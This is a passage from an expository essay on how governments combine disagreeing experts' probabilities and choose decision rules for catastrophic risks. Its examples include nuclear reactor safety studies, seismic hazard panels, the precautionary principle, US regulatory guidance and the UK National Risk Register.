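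Experts also read each other's work, so their estimates may rest on the same evidence. Suppose two experts start from a base rate of 1%, and each then finds evidence that raises their estimate to 5%. If their evidence is independent, someone who knew both pieces should estimate about 22%. If they read the same paper, the estimate should stay at 5%. Both pooling methods give 5% in either case because they don't account for whether the evidence is shared.

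The usual mistake in combining the probabilities of experts who disagree is to count one argument several times. If three people say 0.01% because they all rely on the same model, and a fourth says 5%, equal weights give that model three quarters of the total weight. Counting the model three times instead of once lowers the linear pool from 2.5% to 1.3%, and the logarithmic pool from 0.23% to 0.05%, without any new evidence. The organiser can limit this error by asking all the experts what they relied on and weighting lines of argument rather than people.

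Choosing the panel also sets weights, though less visibly. People who spend their careers on a particular catastrophe probably take it more seriously than average, since those who think it negligible tend to work on something else. A panel of specialists may therefore overestimate the risk, while outsiders may underestimate it because they haven't studied it. No formula corrects for this, so the government should at least publish how it chose the panel and how the pooled figure would change if each member were left out in turn.

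### When experts differ about values as well

An expert's recommendation depends on both how likely she thinks the catastrophe is and how bad she thinks it would be. Economists have proved that a government can't always reach a fair decision by averaging everyone's probabilities, separately averaging everyone's valuations, and then choosing the option with the best expected result.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, set several reasonable-sounding conditions for group decisions. The group's beliefs should depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. If all members share a belief, the group should hold it too. The group should also never choose one option when everybody prefers another. They showed that a group can guarantee all this only by adopting one member's probabilities and ignoring everyone else's.

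In 1995 the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem that doesn't require the group to combine beliefs and values by separate procedures. The group only has to act as if it had some probabilities and values, and to respect unanimous preferences. If its members differ enough in both their probabilities and their values, the group still can't do both unless one member gets their way on everything.

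Averaging probabilities and valuations separately can favor a measure that everyone consulted rejects. For example, a measure costing $20 billion would remove the risk of some catastrophe. The finance minister thinks the catastrophe has a 10% chance and would do $100 billion of harm. The health minister thinks it has a 0.1% chance and would do $10 trillion of harm. Each calculates an expected loss of $10 billion, so both reject the measure. But their average probability is 5.05% and their average valuation is $5.05 trillion, which makes the expected loss $255 billion, far more than the measure costs. Using the logarithmic pool for the probabilities lowers the expected loss to about $53 billion, which is still more than the cost.

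The ministers agree on the answer, but it is not clear that their answer should prevail, because each thinks the other's reason is false. If the health minister is right about the harm and the finance minister is right about the chance, the measure is worth $1 trillion. If the health minister is right about the chance and the finance minister is right about the harm, it is worth $100 million. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argued that society need not follow it. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

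The theorems are less alarming if the group need not respect spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler use a more limited unanimity condition, under which the group can average both beliefs and values linearly. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to update its beliefs as a rational individual would, and finds that it must then average values linearly and beliefs geometrically. So the theory does not settle whether to average experts' probabilities linearly or geometrically. Replacing single probabilities with ranges does not help much either, because *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves another impossibility result for people who share the same range but differ in their values.

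In practice, a government can avoid much of the problem by asking experts only for probabilities and physical consequences, and leaving ministers to decide how much the consequences matter. Nobody then has to average the experts' values, and if the ministers disagree, they can vote.

### The Reactor Safety Study

American nuclear regulators have faced these problems longer than almost anyone. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was. Earlier estimates had differed widely. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the official Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The Commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400).

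No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, so the team could not estimate the probability by counting past cases. Instead, they broke the accident into steps. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a broken pipe, and traces what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to its possible causes. The team found or judged a probability for each step and combined them, so nobody had to guess the chance of a core melt directly. In its press release, the NRC announced that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

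Critics attacked both the calculations and the confident tone. After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, the agency appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, deliberately including past critics and defenders of the study and people who had taken no part in the dispute. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the tree method sound but found serious faults in how the team had applied it.

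In one of the worst cases, the team used a geometric mean to estimate the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail together. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred also disabled the other two, all three would fail once in a million. The team multiplied these two probabilities, took the square root and got one in a billion. A plain average would have been hundreds of times higher. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". They considered the one-in-a-trillion figure absurd, since a common cause can easily disable several rods at once, yet including it had made the answer a thousand times lower than one in a million.

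Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The study might have missed some kinds of accident and underestimated common-cause failures, but it had also allowed too little for operators' ability to improvise. They were sure, however, that it greatly understated its uncertainty. They thought its margin of a factor of five was too small, though they could not say what the right margin was. The nuclear industry's research institute took a different view. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's figures were most likely too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

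The reviewers did not object to expert judgment as such. They noted that the final odds at a racecourse are subjective probabilities and match the results remarkably well, because the people who set them have seen thousands of races. They were much more worried about events nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. For cases like the control rods, they recommended giving upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure, provided the bounds were narrow enough to be useful.

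The NRC accepted the findings. In January 1979 its chairman told Congress in a statement that the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but they could still use its method to compare designs or accident sequences, and the NRC wanted them to do this more.

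This was sensible, because an error that affects every figure in the same way has little effect on their ranking. The study had ranked small leaks, minor operating disturbances and human error among the important contributors to risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Ten weeks after the statement, a minor disturbance at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a small leak through a stuck valve. The operators misread it, and part of the core melted.

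### Earthquakes and the full range of interpretations

The NRC faced another pooling problem in 1989, when Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute each published estimates of the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, report that the two studies had broadly similar medians. But Livermore's estimates were more widely spread, and its means were much higher because a mean is a linear pool, which the highest estimates dominate. The Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) gave Livermore's results both with and without one expert.

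The NRC, the department and the institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which spent four years on the problem and published its *Recommendations for PSHA* in 1997. PSHA, or probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, estimates how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given amount. The committee concluded that the two studies had differed largely because of their methods for questioning experts and combining the answers.

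SSHAC studies come in four levels, from a single analyst reviewing the literature at Level 1 to several panels of experts at Level 4. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) describes how a Level 4 study works. The organisers first assemble a common database. At a series of workshops, "proponent" experts each argue for their own model, including controversial models that are too prominent to ignore. "Evaluator" experts must set aside their own preferred models and question the proponents. Each evaluator, or small team of evaluators, then builds a logic tree, which lists the defensible models and values and gives each a weight.

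The evaluators see how their choices affect the calculated hazard, challenge one another and revise their trees, but they don't have to reach a consensus. A facilitator combines the trees, normally with equal weights, while a separate review panel observes the whole process. The evaluators try to represent the "center, body, and range" of the interpretations that well-informed specialists would hold if they had all studied the same material. This deals with part of the selection problem, because a model can get its due weight even if none of the evaluators believes in it.

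The procedure is slow and expensive. Hanks and colleagues report that Level 4 studies take three to four years. The Level 4 study for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, used six teams of three experts on the sources of earthquakes and seven more experts on how the ground would shake. Renault (2014) reports in *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants* that Switzerland's first study ran from 2000 to 2004, and that the plants' owners then decided to refine it. The refinement ran from 2008 to 2013 and involved 25 key experts, according to swissnuclear (2024). Hanks and colleagues report that the Electric Power Research Institute chose Level 3 for a 2004 study of ground motion in eastern North America to avoid the high cost of Level 4.

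It is also hard to show that the money buys a better answer. Hanks and colleagues, who strongly support the procedure, admit that the only way to check whether a panel has captured the full range of specialists' views would be to repeat the study with different people, which nobody had done. Different people might be hard to find, because only five or six Americans stood out as leaders in estimating ground motion, and they had taken part in one study after another for at least 20 years. Several studies may therefore agree largely because they relied on the same few people.

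Hanks and colleagues also advise against recording the evaluators' early estimates, because they think people who have to explain every change will learn more slowly. They have a point, but an outsider who sees only the final estimates can't tell why the evaluators changed their minds, which is also a problem with Delphi.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared thirty hazard studies, about half of which had followed the SSHAC guidelines. The level of the study made little difference to how much uncertainty it reported. Studies that had not followed the guidelines varied more, but much of this came from two outliers, one of them a Livermore study that predated them. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest that strict regulators and the influence of SSHAC may have improved these studies too. Only three of the thirty were at Level 4, so the comparison is a weak test of that level, which is the most expensive.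 It also doesn't test accuracy, because a study can report a typical amount of uncertainty and still be wrong.

Even with a complete range of estimates, engineers need a single figure to build to, and they often use the mean. For fairly common levels of shaking, the mean is usually close to the median. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas note that for the rarest and most violent shaking, the mean often rises to around the 84th percentile, which is higher than about five-sixths of the weighted estimates.

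## Choosing a rule for the decision

An engineer who builds to the mean already follows a decision rule, which is to act on a single pooled probability however far apart the experts were. Governments can choose other rules, some of which use the experts' whole range. In the example at the start, one group of experts puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 5% and the other puts it at 0.01%, and a measure costing $10 billion would halve that chance. Under most of the rules, the government should buy the measure, but the rules' results differ much more when the measure carries a danger of its own.

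### Expected value and the break-even probability

Under the expected value rule, the government adds each option's cost to its expected loss and picks the option with the smaller total. With the linear pool's 2.5%, waiting has an expected loss of about $250 billion. Buying the measure lowers that to $125 billion and adds $10 billion in cost, for a total of $135 billion. With the logarithmic pool's 0.23%, the benefit is about $11.4 billion, barely more than the cost. If the measure cut the chance by 40% instead of half, the benefit would be $9.2 billion, and the government should not buy it.

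The break-even probability is the probability of catastrophe at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

In the example this is $10 billion divided by half of $10 trillion, or 0.2%. Ministers then only have to decide whether the chance is above or below 0.2%, which may be easier than agreeing on a figure.

Ministers still need to judge how far to trust each group. Under the linear pool, the measure is worth its cost if the worried group gets at least about 4% of the weight. Under the logarithmic pool, the threshold is about 48%. The linear pool is appropriate when a minister is unsure which group has the right model, so a minister who gives the worried group a one-in-ten chance of being right should adopt the measure. The case is much closer if the sceptics have evidence that the worried group lacks.

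The break-even probability also depends on the size of the loss. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability rises to 2%, only slightly below the linear pool's 2.5%.

### Rules that use the whole range

Under the minimax regret rule, a government works out how far each option could fall short of the best available choice, a gap called regret, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the government waits and the worried group is right, it has passed up a measure worth $250 billion to save $10 billion, a regret of $240 billion. If it buys the measure and the sceptics are right, it has paid $10 billion for a benefit of $0.5 billion, a regret of $9.5 billion. Under this rule it should buy the measure, because the largest regret from buying is smaller.

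With only two options, this rule means averaging the highest and lowest credences and acting if the result is above the break-even probability. The other experts' credences have no influence. If 99 experts said 0.01% and one said 5%, the linear pool would be 0.06% and the measure would not be worth its cost. But the two regrets would still be $240 billion for not acting and $9.5 billion for acting, so this rule would favor the measure.

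The calculation above compares expected results under each group's credence, but a minister might instead compare how much the government would regret each possible mistake. If it didn't buy a measure that would have prevented the catastrophe, its regret would be almost $10 trillion. If it bought the measure needlessly, its regret would be $10 billion. A government that minimized its largest possible regret would pay up to $5 trillion for the measure at any probability above zero. This is a mistake because it ignores how likely the catastrophe is, and Mathews reasoned in much the same way about swine flu.

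Strict maximin compares only the worst outcome under each option. If the government waits, the worst outcome is a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If it buys the measure, the worst outcome is the same catastrophe plus the $10 billion spent on the measure. Under maximin, the government should therefore refuse the measure, despite the rule's reputation for extreme caution, because the measure only makes the catastrophe less likely and maximin ignores likelihood. By the same logic, a measure that removed the danger completely would be worth buying at any price below $10 trillion.

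Phillips-Robins makes a similar point about pandemics. No policy can rule out the worst case, so maximin does not help an official choose among policies. Maximin can also forbid too much. In one of Phillips-Robins's examples, a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives, but experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem. A regulator following maximin would have to reject the drug.

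The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a different rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). The government first decides which credences it takes seriously. It then calculates each option's expected loss under every one of them and picks the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. In the example, the worst credence for both options is 5%. At that credence, waiting has an expected loss of $500 billion and buying the measure has one of $260 billion, including its cost, so the government should buy. Unlike strict maximin, this rule accounts for how much the measure lowers the chance of a catastrophe, because it averages over the possible outcomes at the worst credence.

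| Rule | Figure for waiting | Figure for buying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, linear pool | $250 billion | $135 billion | Buy |
| Expected value, logarithmic pool | $22.9 billion | $21.4 billion | Buy, narrowly |
| Minimax regret | $240 billion | $9.5 billion | Buy |
| Strict maximin | $10,000 billion | $10,010 billion | Wait |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | $500 billion | $260 billion | Buy |

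Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule fits a common reaction to unknown odds. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes the classic experiment. One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single estimate of the chance of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because if red is less likely than a half, blue must be more likely. People behave as though they assume the worst about whichever colour they need.

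Farber thinks this may be sensible outside the laboratory, though economists often treat it as a mistake. If two models of a danger have completely different implications, the people using them probably don't understand the danger, and the truth may be something neither model allows for. That is a good reason to want a margin of safety, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be.

The main weakness of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is that the most alarmed expert on the panel can determine the decision. If someone who puts the chance at 50% joined the panel, then under the rule the government should be willing to pay up to $2.5 trillion for the measure. Better evidence from the sceptics would change this only if it persuaded the government to drop the 50% from its set. The choice of which credences to take seriously therefore largely determines the decision.

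Farber prefers a compromise called α-maxmin. The official takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best expected results, where α is the weight on the worst. When α is 1, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. In the example, the government should buy the measure if α is above about 4%, the same threshold as for the linear pool, because α is here the weight on the worried group. Farber likes the method because it leaves officials with questions that a politician or voter can understand, such as what worst case is plausible enough to consider and how pessimistic to be. I don't expect agreement on "plausible enough" to come easily, since it is in effect a probability threshold.

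A more elaborate rule by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji requires a numerical weight for every model, and the experts usually cannot agree on those weights.

### Looking for options that do tolerably well

In robust decision-making, analysts look for an option that does tolerably well across many models, rather than the best option. RAND developed the best-known version. Analysts start with a few candidate plans and run computer models of each under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They search the results for the conditions under which each plan fails, redesign the plans to cope with those conditions, and run the models again. Farber compares the process to stress-testing, except that analysts also test plans under favourable conditions and change them as they go.

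RAND researchers used the method to study water shortages in the American south-west. Groves, Fischbach and colleagues (2013), in *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River*, found that the water level in Lake Mead was vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged below 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million. People could look for plans that would cope with these conditions without first agreeing on how likely they were. Water managers also learned from the finding which measurements to watch.

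In the running example, suppose ministers decide that they can tolerate a total of up to $200 billion in cost and expected loss, whichever group is right. If the worried group is right, the total is $500 billion for waiting and $260 billion for the measure, so both options fail. The analysts might then add a second $10 billion measure that halves the remaining chance of catastrophe. The two measures together pass, because their total is $145 billion if the worried group is right and about $20 billion if the sceptics are.

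However, the ministers chose the $200 billion limit, and a limit of $300 billion would have made the second measure unnecessary. Someone also has to decide which models to include. A plan that fails in 50 of 1,000 computer runs does not necessarily have a 5% chance of failing, because the analysts chose the runs to cover the range of possibilities, not in proportion to their likelihood. Ministers choosing between plans that fail in different kinds of future will need to ask which future is more likely. Robust decision-making is most useful when it leads to a plan that avoids this choice.

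### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

So far the catastrophe has had a fixed cost of $10 trillion. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman concluded that when nobody knows how large the loss could be, the extreme possibilities can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis.

His argument combines an assumption about how harm grows as losses get larger with one about how quickly the probability of those losses falls. Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are. Suppose each halving of the world's consumption does twice as much harm to welfare as the one before. If each further halving is only a quarter as likely as the last, the expected harm from each step shrinks and the total is finite. But if each is half as likely, every step adds the same expected harm, and the total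 has no limit.

Weitzman's second assumption is that the chance of extreme losses falls slowly. Even if a quantity follows a bell curve, someone estimating its width from a few observations should use a distribution with fatter tails, because the true curve may be wider than it looks. Catastrophes are rare, so there are always few observations. Under these assumptions the expected loss is infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. As Phillips-Robins explains, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly all its income to avoid the risk.

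Weitzman did not think society should do this. He proposed limiting the loss, based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation or humanity. But the answer then depends on the limit. In the illustration, the expected loss doubles if the analyst stops counting losses when consumption falls to a sixty-fourth of today's level instead of an eighth, and no data show where the limit should be.

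William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the infinite result requires both sufficiently fat tails and a welfare loss that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay any amount to avoid an infinitesimal risk of ruin, which they plainly would not. He also ran his own climate model with very high values for warming and damage, and the economy collapsed only if governments also failed to cut emissions as the damage became apparent.

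Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. His point about governments responding in time applies to dangers that develop slowly enough to notice, and a pandemic may not. It also does not refute Weitzman's more modest claim that a cost-benefit analysis of a catastrophe can depend mainly on the part of the distribution with the least evidence.

Nordhaus and Weitzman gave more similar practical advice than their theoretical disagreement suggests. In a passage that Farber quotes, Nordhaus compares emitting carbon dioxide to spinning a roulette wheel every year. He recommends paying an insurance premium to avoid the worst results, including tipping points nobody has discovered, but admits that it is hard to say how large the premium should be. Weitzman and Gernot Wagner later recommended a carbon price high enough to keep warming well below six degrees.

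Very small probabilities can distort a decision even when every figure is finite. Phillips-Robins says some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", an arrangement of quarks that would crush the Earth into a dense sphere. The chance was extremely slim, but if extinction is bad enough, almost any chance would justify banning accelerators, and anyone could stop a project by naming a way it might end the world.

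Phillips-Robins replies that a claim should become less credible as it becomes more extravagant. An official may reasonably believe that a programme will save ten lives, but should suspect an error in the evaluation if told that it will save billions. In some statistical models, this suspicion grows so fast that the programme's expected value falls as the claimed benefit rises. Phillips-Robins would therefore have agencies start with the numbers but also give a plausible account in words of how the harm could occur and how the measure would prevent it. This requirement would help agencies dismiss fears about strangelets, but not the risk in the running example, which qualified experts put at 5%.

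### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the view that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious harm. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 Earth Summit. It applies to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and mentions only "cost-effective measures". It rules out a common bad argument for delay, but a government could accept it and still use almost any of the rules in the table.

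Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, says the proponent of an activity should bear that burden. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) says activities should not proceed where their potential adverse effects are not fully understood.

There is a good practical argument for shifting the burden of proof to the company. A company that wants to sell a chemical usually knows more about it than the regulator does, and it can pay for tests out of the profits. If the regulator has to prove harm first, the company has a reason not to look for any. But safety is harder to prove when the possible harm is rare and enormous, because a short record without accidents cannot exclude a small chance of one.

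The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objection is that precautions carry risks too. Phillips-Robins gives the example of missile defence, which could make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke one. If the principle forbids any choice that might lead to a catastrophe, it forbids both building the defences and doing without them.

In practice, people escape this paralysis by noticing some risks and overlooking others. A burden of proof that falls on "whoever creates the risk" also treats natural dangers differently from man-made ones. In 1976, for example, a strict burden of proof would have required the government to show that the swine flu vaccine was safe, but nobody would have had to show anything about the virus, because it arose naturally.

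Suppose the measure in the running example could itself cause a catastrophe. It still costs $10 billion and halves the original chance, but experts agree it has a 0.1% chance of causing a different $10 trillion catastrophe. This adds $10 billion to the measure's expected cost, so the break-even probability doubles to 0.4%. The measure is still worth buying under the linear pool, but no longer under the logarithmic pool.

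Suppose experts also disagree about the new danger, with half putting it at 0.001% and half at 3%. The danger hardly matters at the lower figure, but at the higher one it adds $300 billion to the expected cost, more than the measure could save even if the first group is right about the original catastrophe.

| Rule | No danger of its own | Agreed danger of 0.1% | Disputed danger, 0.001% or 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
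| Expected value, linear pool | Buy | Buy | Wait |
| Expected value, logarithmic pool | Buy, narrowly | Wait | Wait |
| Minimax regret | Buy | Buy | Wait |
| Strict maximin | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | Buy | Buy | Wait |

In the last column, the largest regret is about $310 billion if the government buys and about $240 billion if it waits. The worst expected loss is $560 billion if it buys and $500 billion if it waits. The cautious rules now favour waiting, because the most alarming estimate is of the risk from the precaution itself. A government that asks experts only about the original danger would miss this, so it should question them about the precaution in the same way.

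Sunstein has defended narrower precautionary principles for catastrophes, which Farber lists from mildest to strictest. Under the mildest, regulators must consider even very unlikely catastrophes. The next adds a margin of safety, like buying insurance, with the size of the margin depending on its cost. Under the strictest, regulators identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. More recently, Sunstein has endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, with limits to prevent absurd results.

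The insurance version seems the most useful of these because it allows a government to pay somewhat more than a precaution's expected benefit but still requires someone to consider the price. The strictest version needs a way to decide which catastrophes qualify. Phillips-Robins objects that any threshold of plausibility reintroduces probabilities, since a 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable even if a 0.001% chance of a pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. If officials have numbers good enough to set the threshold, Phillips-Robins argues, they might as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis. This overstates the case a little, because officials can often tell that a probability is above some low threshold without knowing whether it is 1% or 10%.

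### Several catastrophes at once

A government that applies a sensible rule to each catastrophe separately can still spend too much in total. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that adopting a set of measures can be a mistake even if each would be worth adopting alone.

Suppose society faces three equally serious dangers. It would permanently give up 20% of its consumption to remove any one of them, and removing each costs 15%. Considered separately, each is worth removing. But paying to remove the first leaves society poorer, so the sacrifice for the second hurts more, and the sacrifice for the third more still. Removing one danger also means fewer catastrophes and higher consumption in the future, which reduces the value of removing the next.

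Martin and Pindyck derive a formula for choosing among such measures. Let *w* be the share of consumption that society would give up to remove a danger, τ the share that removing it costs, and η a number describing how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. For values of η above 1, they define

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

for each danger. The government should choose the set of dangers that maximises

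(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s).

The benefits of removing several dangers add, while the costs multiply. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the income, and in the example each B is 0.25 and each K is about 0.176. Removing one danger is then as good as a permanent 6.3% rise in consumption, removing two is as good as an 8.4% rise, and removing all three is as good as a 7.5% rise. The government should therefore remove two of the dangers and leave the third, even though all three are identical.

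This hardly matters for small projects, because none of them noticeably changes how rich society is. A government could buy dozens of measures like the $10 billion one before the interaction became important. Martin and Pindyck's result applies to precautions that would take up a large part of the economy, either individually or together. It is a reason for someone in the finance ministry to consider all the proposed precautions together, which separate departments have little reason to do.

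### The rules governments actually use

In the United States, federal agencies follow Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on analysing proposed regulations. The office issued it in 2003 and replaced it on 9 November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to other final rules from the start of 2025. On 31 January 2025, the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) directed the office to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 one, which it did in February. The 2003 version remains in force, although Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, argues for an update.

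The change in discount rate matters most for distant catastrophes. Under the 2003 Circular, agencies discount future benefits at 3% and 7% a year, whereas the 2023 version used 2%. A $10 trillion loss in fifty years counts as $3.7 trillion today at 2%, $2.3 trillion at 3%, and $340 billion at 7%. The 2003 Circular also lets agencies try a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations.

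The 2003 Circular is basically an expected value rule, with some allowance for missing probabilities. If scientific uncertainty is too great, an agency may present several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each one is. Farber complains that the Circular gives agencies no advice on how to construct or use the scenarios. The Circular also calls for a break-even analysis when agencies cannot quantify important benefits.

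The Circular covers only regulations, so it would not apply to other government decisions about catastrophes, such as whether to buy a stockpile. A regulation that passes the Circular's cost-benefit test may also have to satisfy the 2025 order, which requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new one's costs. These limits apply to costs, so a large expected benefit does not exempt a regulation from them. The order does exempt regulations on homeland security and several related subjects, and it allows waivers in emergencies.

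Homeland security is also where agencies have used break-even analysis most, because they rarely have a credible probability for a terrorist attack. Willis and LaTourrette (2008), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, applied it to a rule requiring travellers to show passports or similar documents at American land borders. They used an insurance-industry model's estimate that terrorism would cost the country $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how one values casualties. The rule would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 7% to 13%. If the true risk were half as large, the rule would have to reduce it by 14% to 26%.

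The calculation showed that supporting the rule required believing that a document check would prevent a tenth of the losses from terrorism. It did not test that belief, and an agency can easily stop at this point and let readers assume that it is true. The method is more informative when the answer is implausible. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart calculated that the increase in American homeland security spending since 2001 would be justified only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, like the attempted bombing of Times Square in 2010.

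Under the European Commission's *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* (2000), officials should first have scientists evaluate the risk as completely as possible. If the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but leaves the risk uncertain, politicians decide whether to act. Any measure should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and consistent with measures in similar cases. Officials should also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. The Commission does not make it a general rule that producers must prove their products safe, though it accepts that requirement for products such as medicines and pesticides that need approval before sale.

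The Commission also said that officials should take due account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it have recognised credibility and reputation. That would bring the worried group in the running example into the discussion even if it were small. The Commission does not say how much weight such a view should get, and it offers no numerical rule for deciding when a concern is serious enough to act on.

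The European Court of First Instance ruled on a dispute of this kind in 2002. The European Union had banned the antibiotic virginiamycin from animal feed for fear that it would make bacteria resistant to related drugs used in human medicine. The Union's own scientific committee had concluded that there was no immediate risk to public health, and the manufacturer, Pfizer, challenged the ban. The court upheld it. It held that a government could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, but did not have to wait until the danger was proven. The government could also depart from its scientific committee's opinion, provided that it gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard.

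## Planning for a reasonable worst case: pandemics and national risk registers

A government preparing for a pandemic needs to know how many people might fall ill or die, so that hospitals, mortuaries and suppliers can all plan for the same emergency. An expected loss doesn't provide these figures. The United Kingdom therefore writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each serious risk, meaning the worst version that planners consider plausible, and compares the scenarios in a national register. The country was badly prepared for Covid-19, even though the government's assessments had ranked pandemic influenza as its most serious civil emergency from 2005 until the eve of that pandemic.

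### How the register is made

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates other British departments, keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment. It also publishes a shorter version for businesses, charities and emergency planners. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July 2026. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

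Each risk has an owner, usually a department, such as the health department for pandemics. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*, owners consult experts and write a scenario, leaving out highly unlikely variations. They then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period.

Risk owners assess the likelihood of accidents, diseases and natural hazards over five years, using data, modelling and expert judgment. The period is two years for terrorism, cyber attacks and other malicious threats, because these can change much more quickly. Analysts estimate the likelihood of these threats from what attackers intend, what they are capable of and how vulnerable their targets are.

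Owners also score the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine these into one impact score. Likelihood and impact each get a score from 1 to 5. The likelihood bands below come from the 2026 edition, and the impact examples come from the 2025 edition.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
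| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the owners' work, looking for missing information, uncertain assumptions and inconsistent impact scores. Finally, the Cabinet Office plots the risks on a chart, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Slower dangers such as climate change, and many of officials' concerns about AI, go into a separate analysis that uses other methods.

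The scenarios are deliberately specific. Guidance for the 2019 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, reminded planners that a scenario set in one city did not rule out a similar event in another, perhaps with a different likelihood or impact.

### What happens to disagreement

In the running example, the sceptics' 0.01% scores 1 on the register's scale, and the worried group's 5% is on the border between 3 and 4. The department that owns the risk has to choose one score. The linear pool gives a 2.5% chance, which scores 3. The logarithmic pool gives 0.23%, which scores 2. If the department accepts the sceptics' estimate, the score is 1. The chart shows only one dot in each case, so readers can't tell how the department arrived at it.

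On each risk's own page, the register shows some of the uncertainty by extending lines from the dot when the evidence is poor. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which applies a similar method to health risks, uses arrows that cross one boundary between scores for moderate confidence and two for low confidence. But such an arrow could mean that all the experts were unsure, or that two groups were each confident of very different answers. A minister would want to know which, because in the second case it is worth finding out what the groups disagree about.

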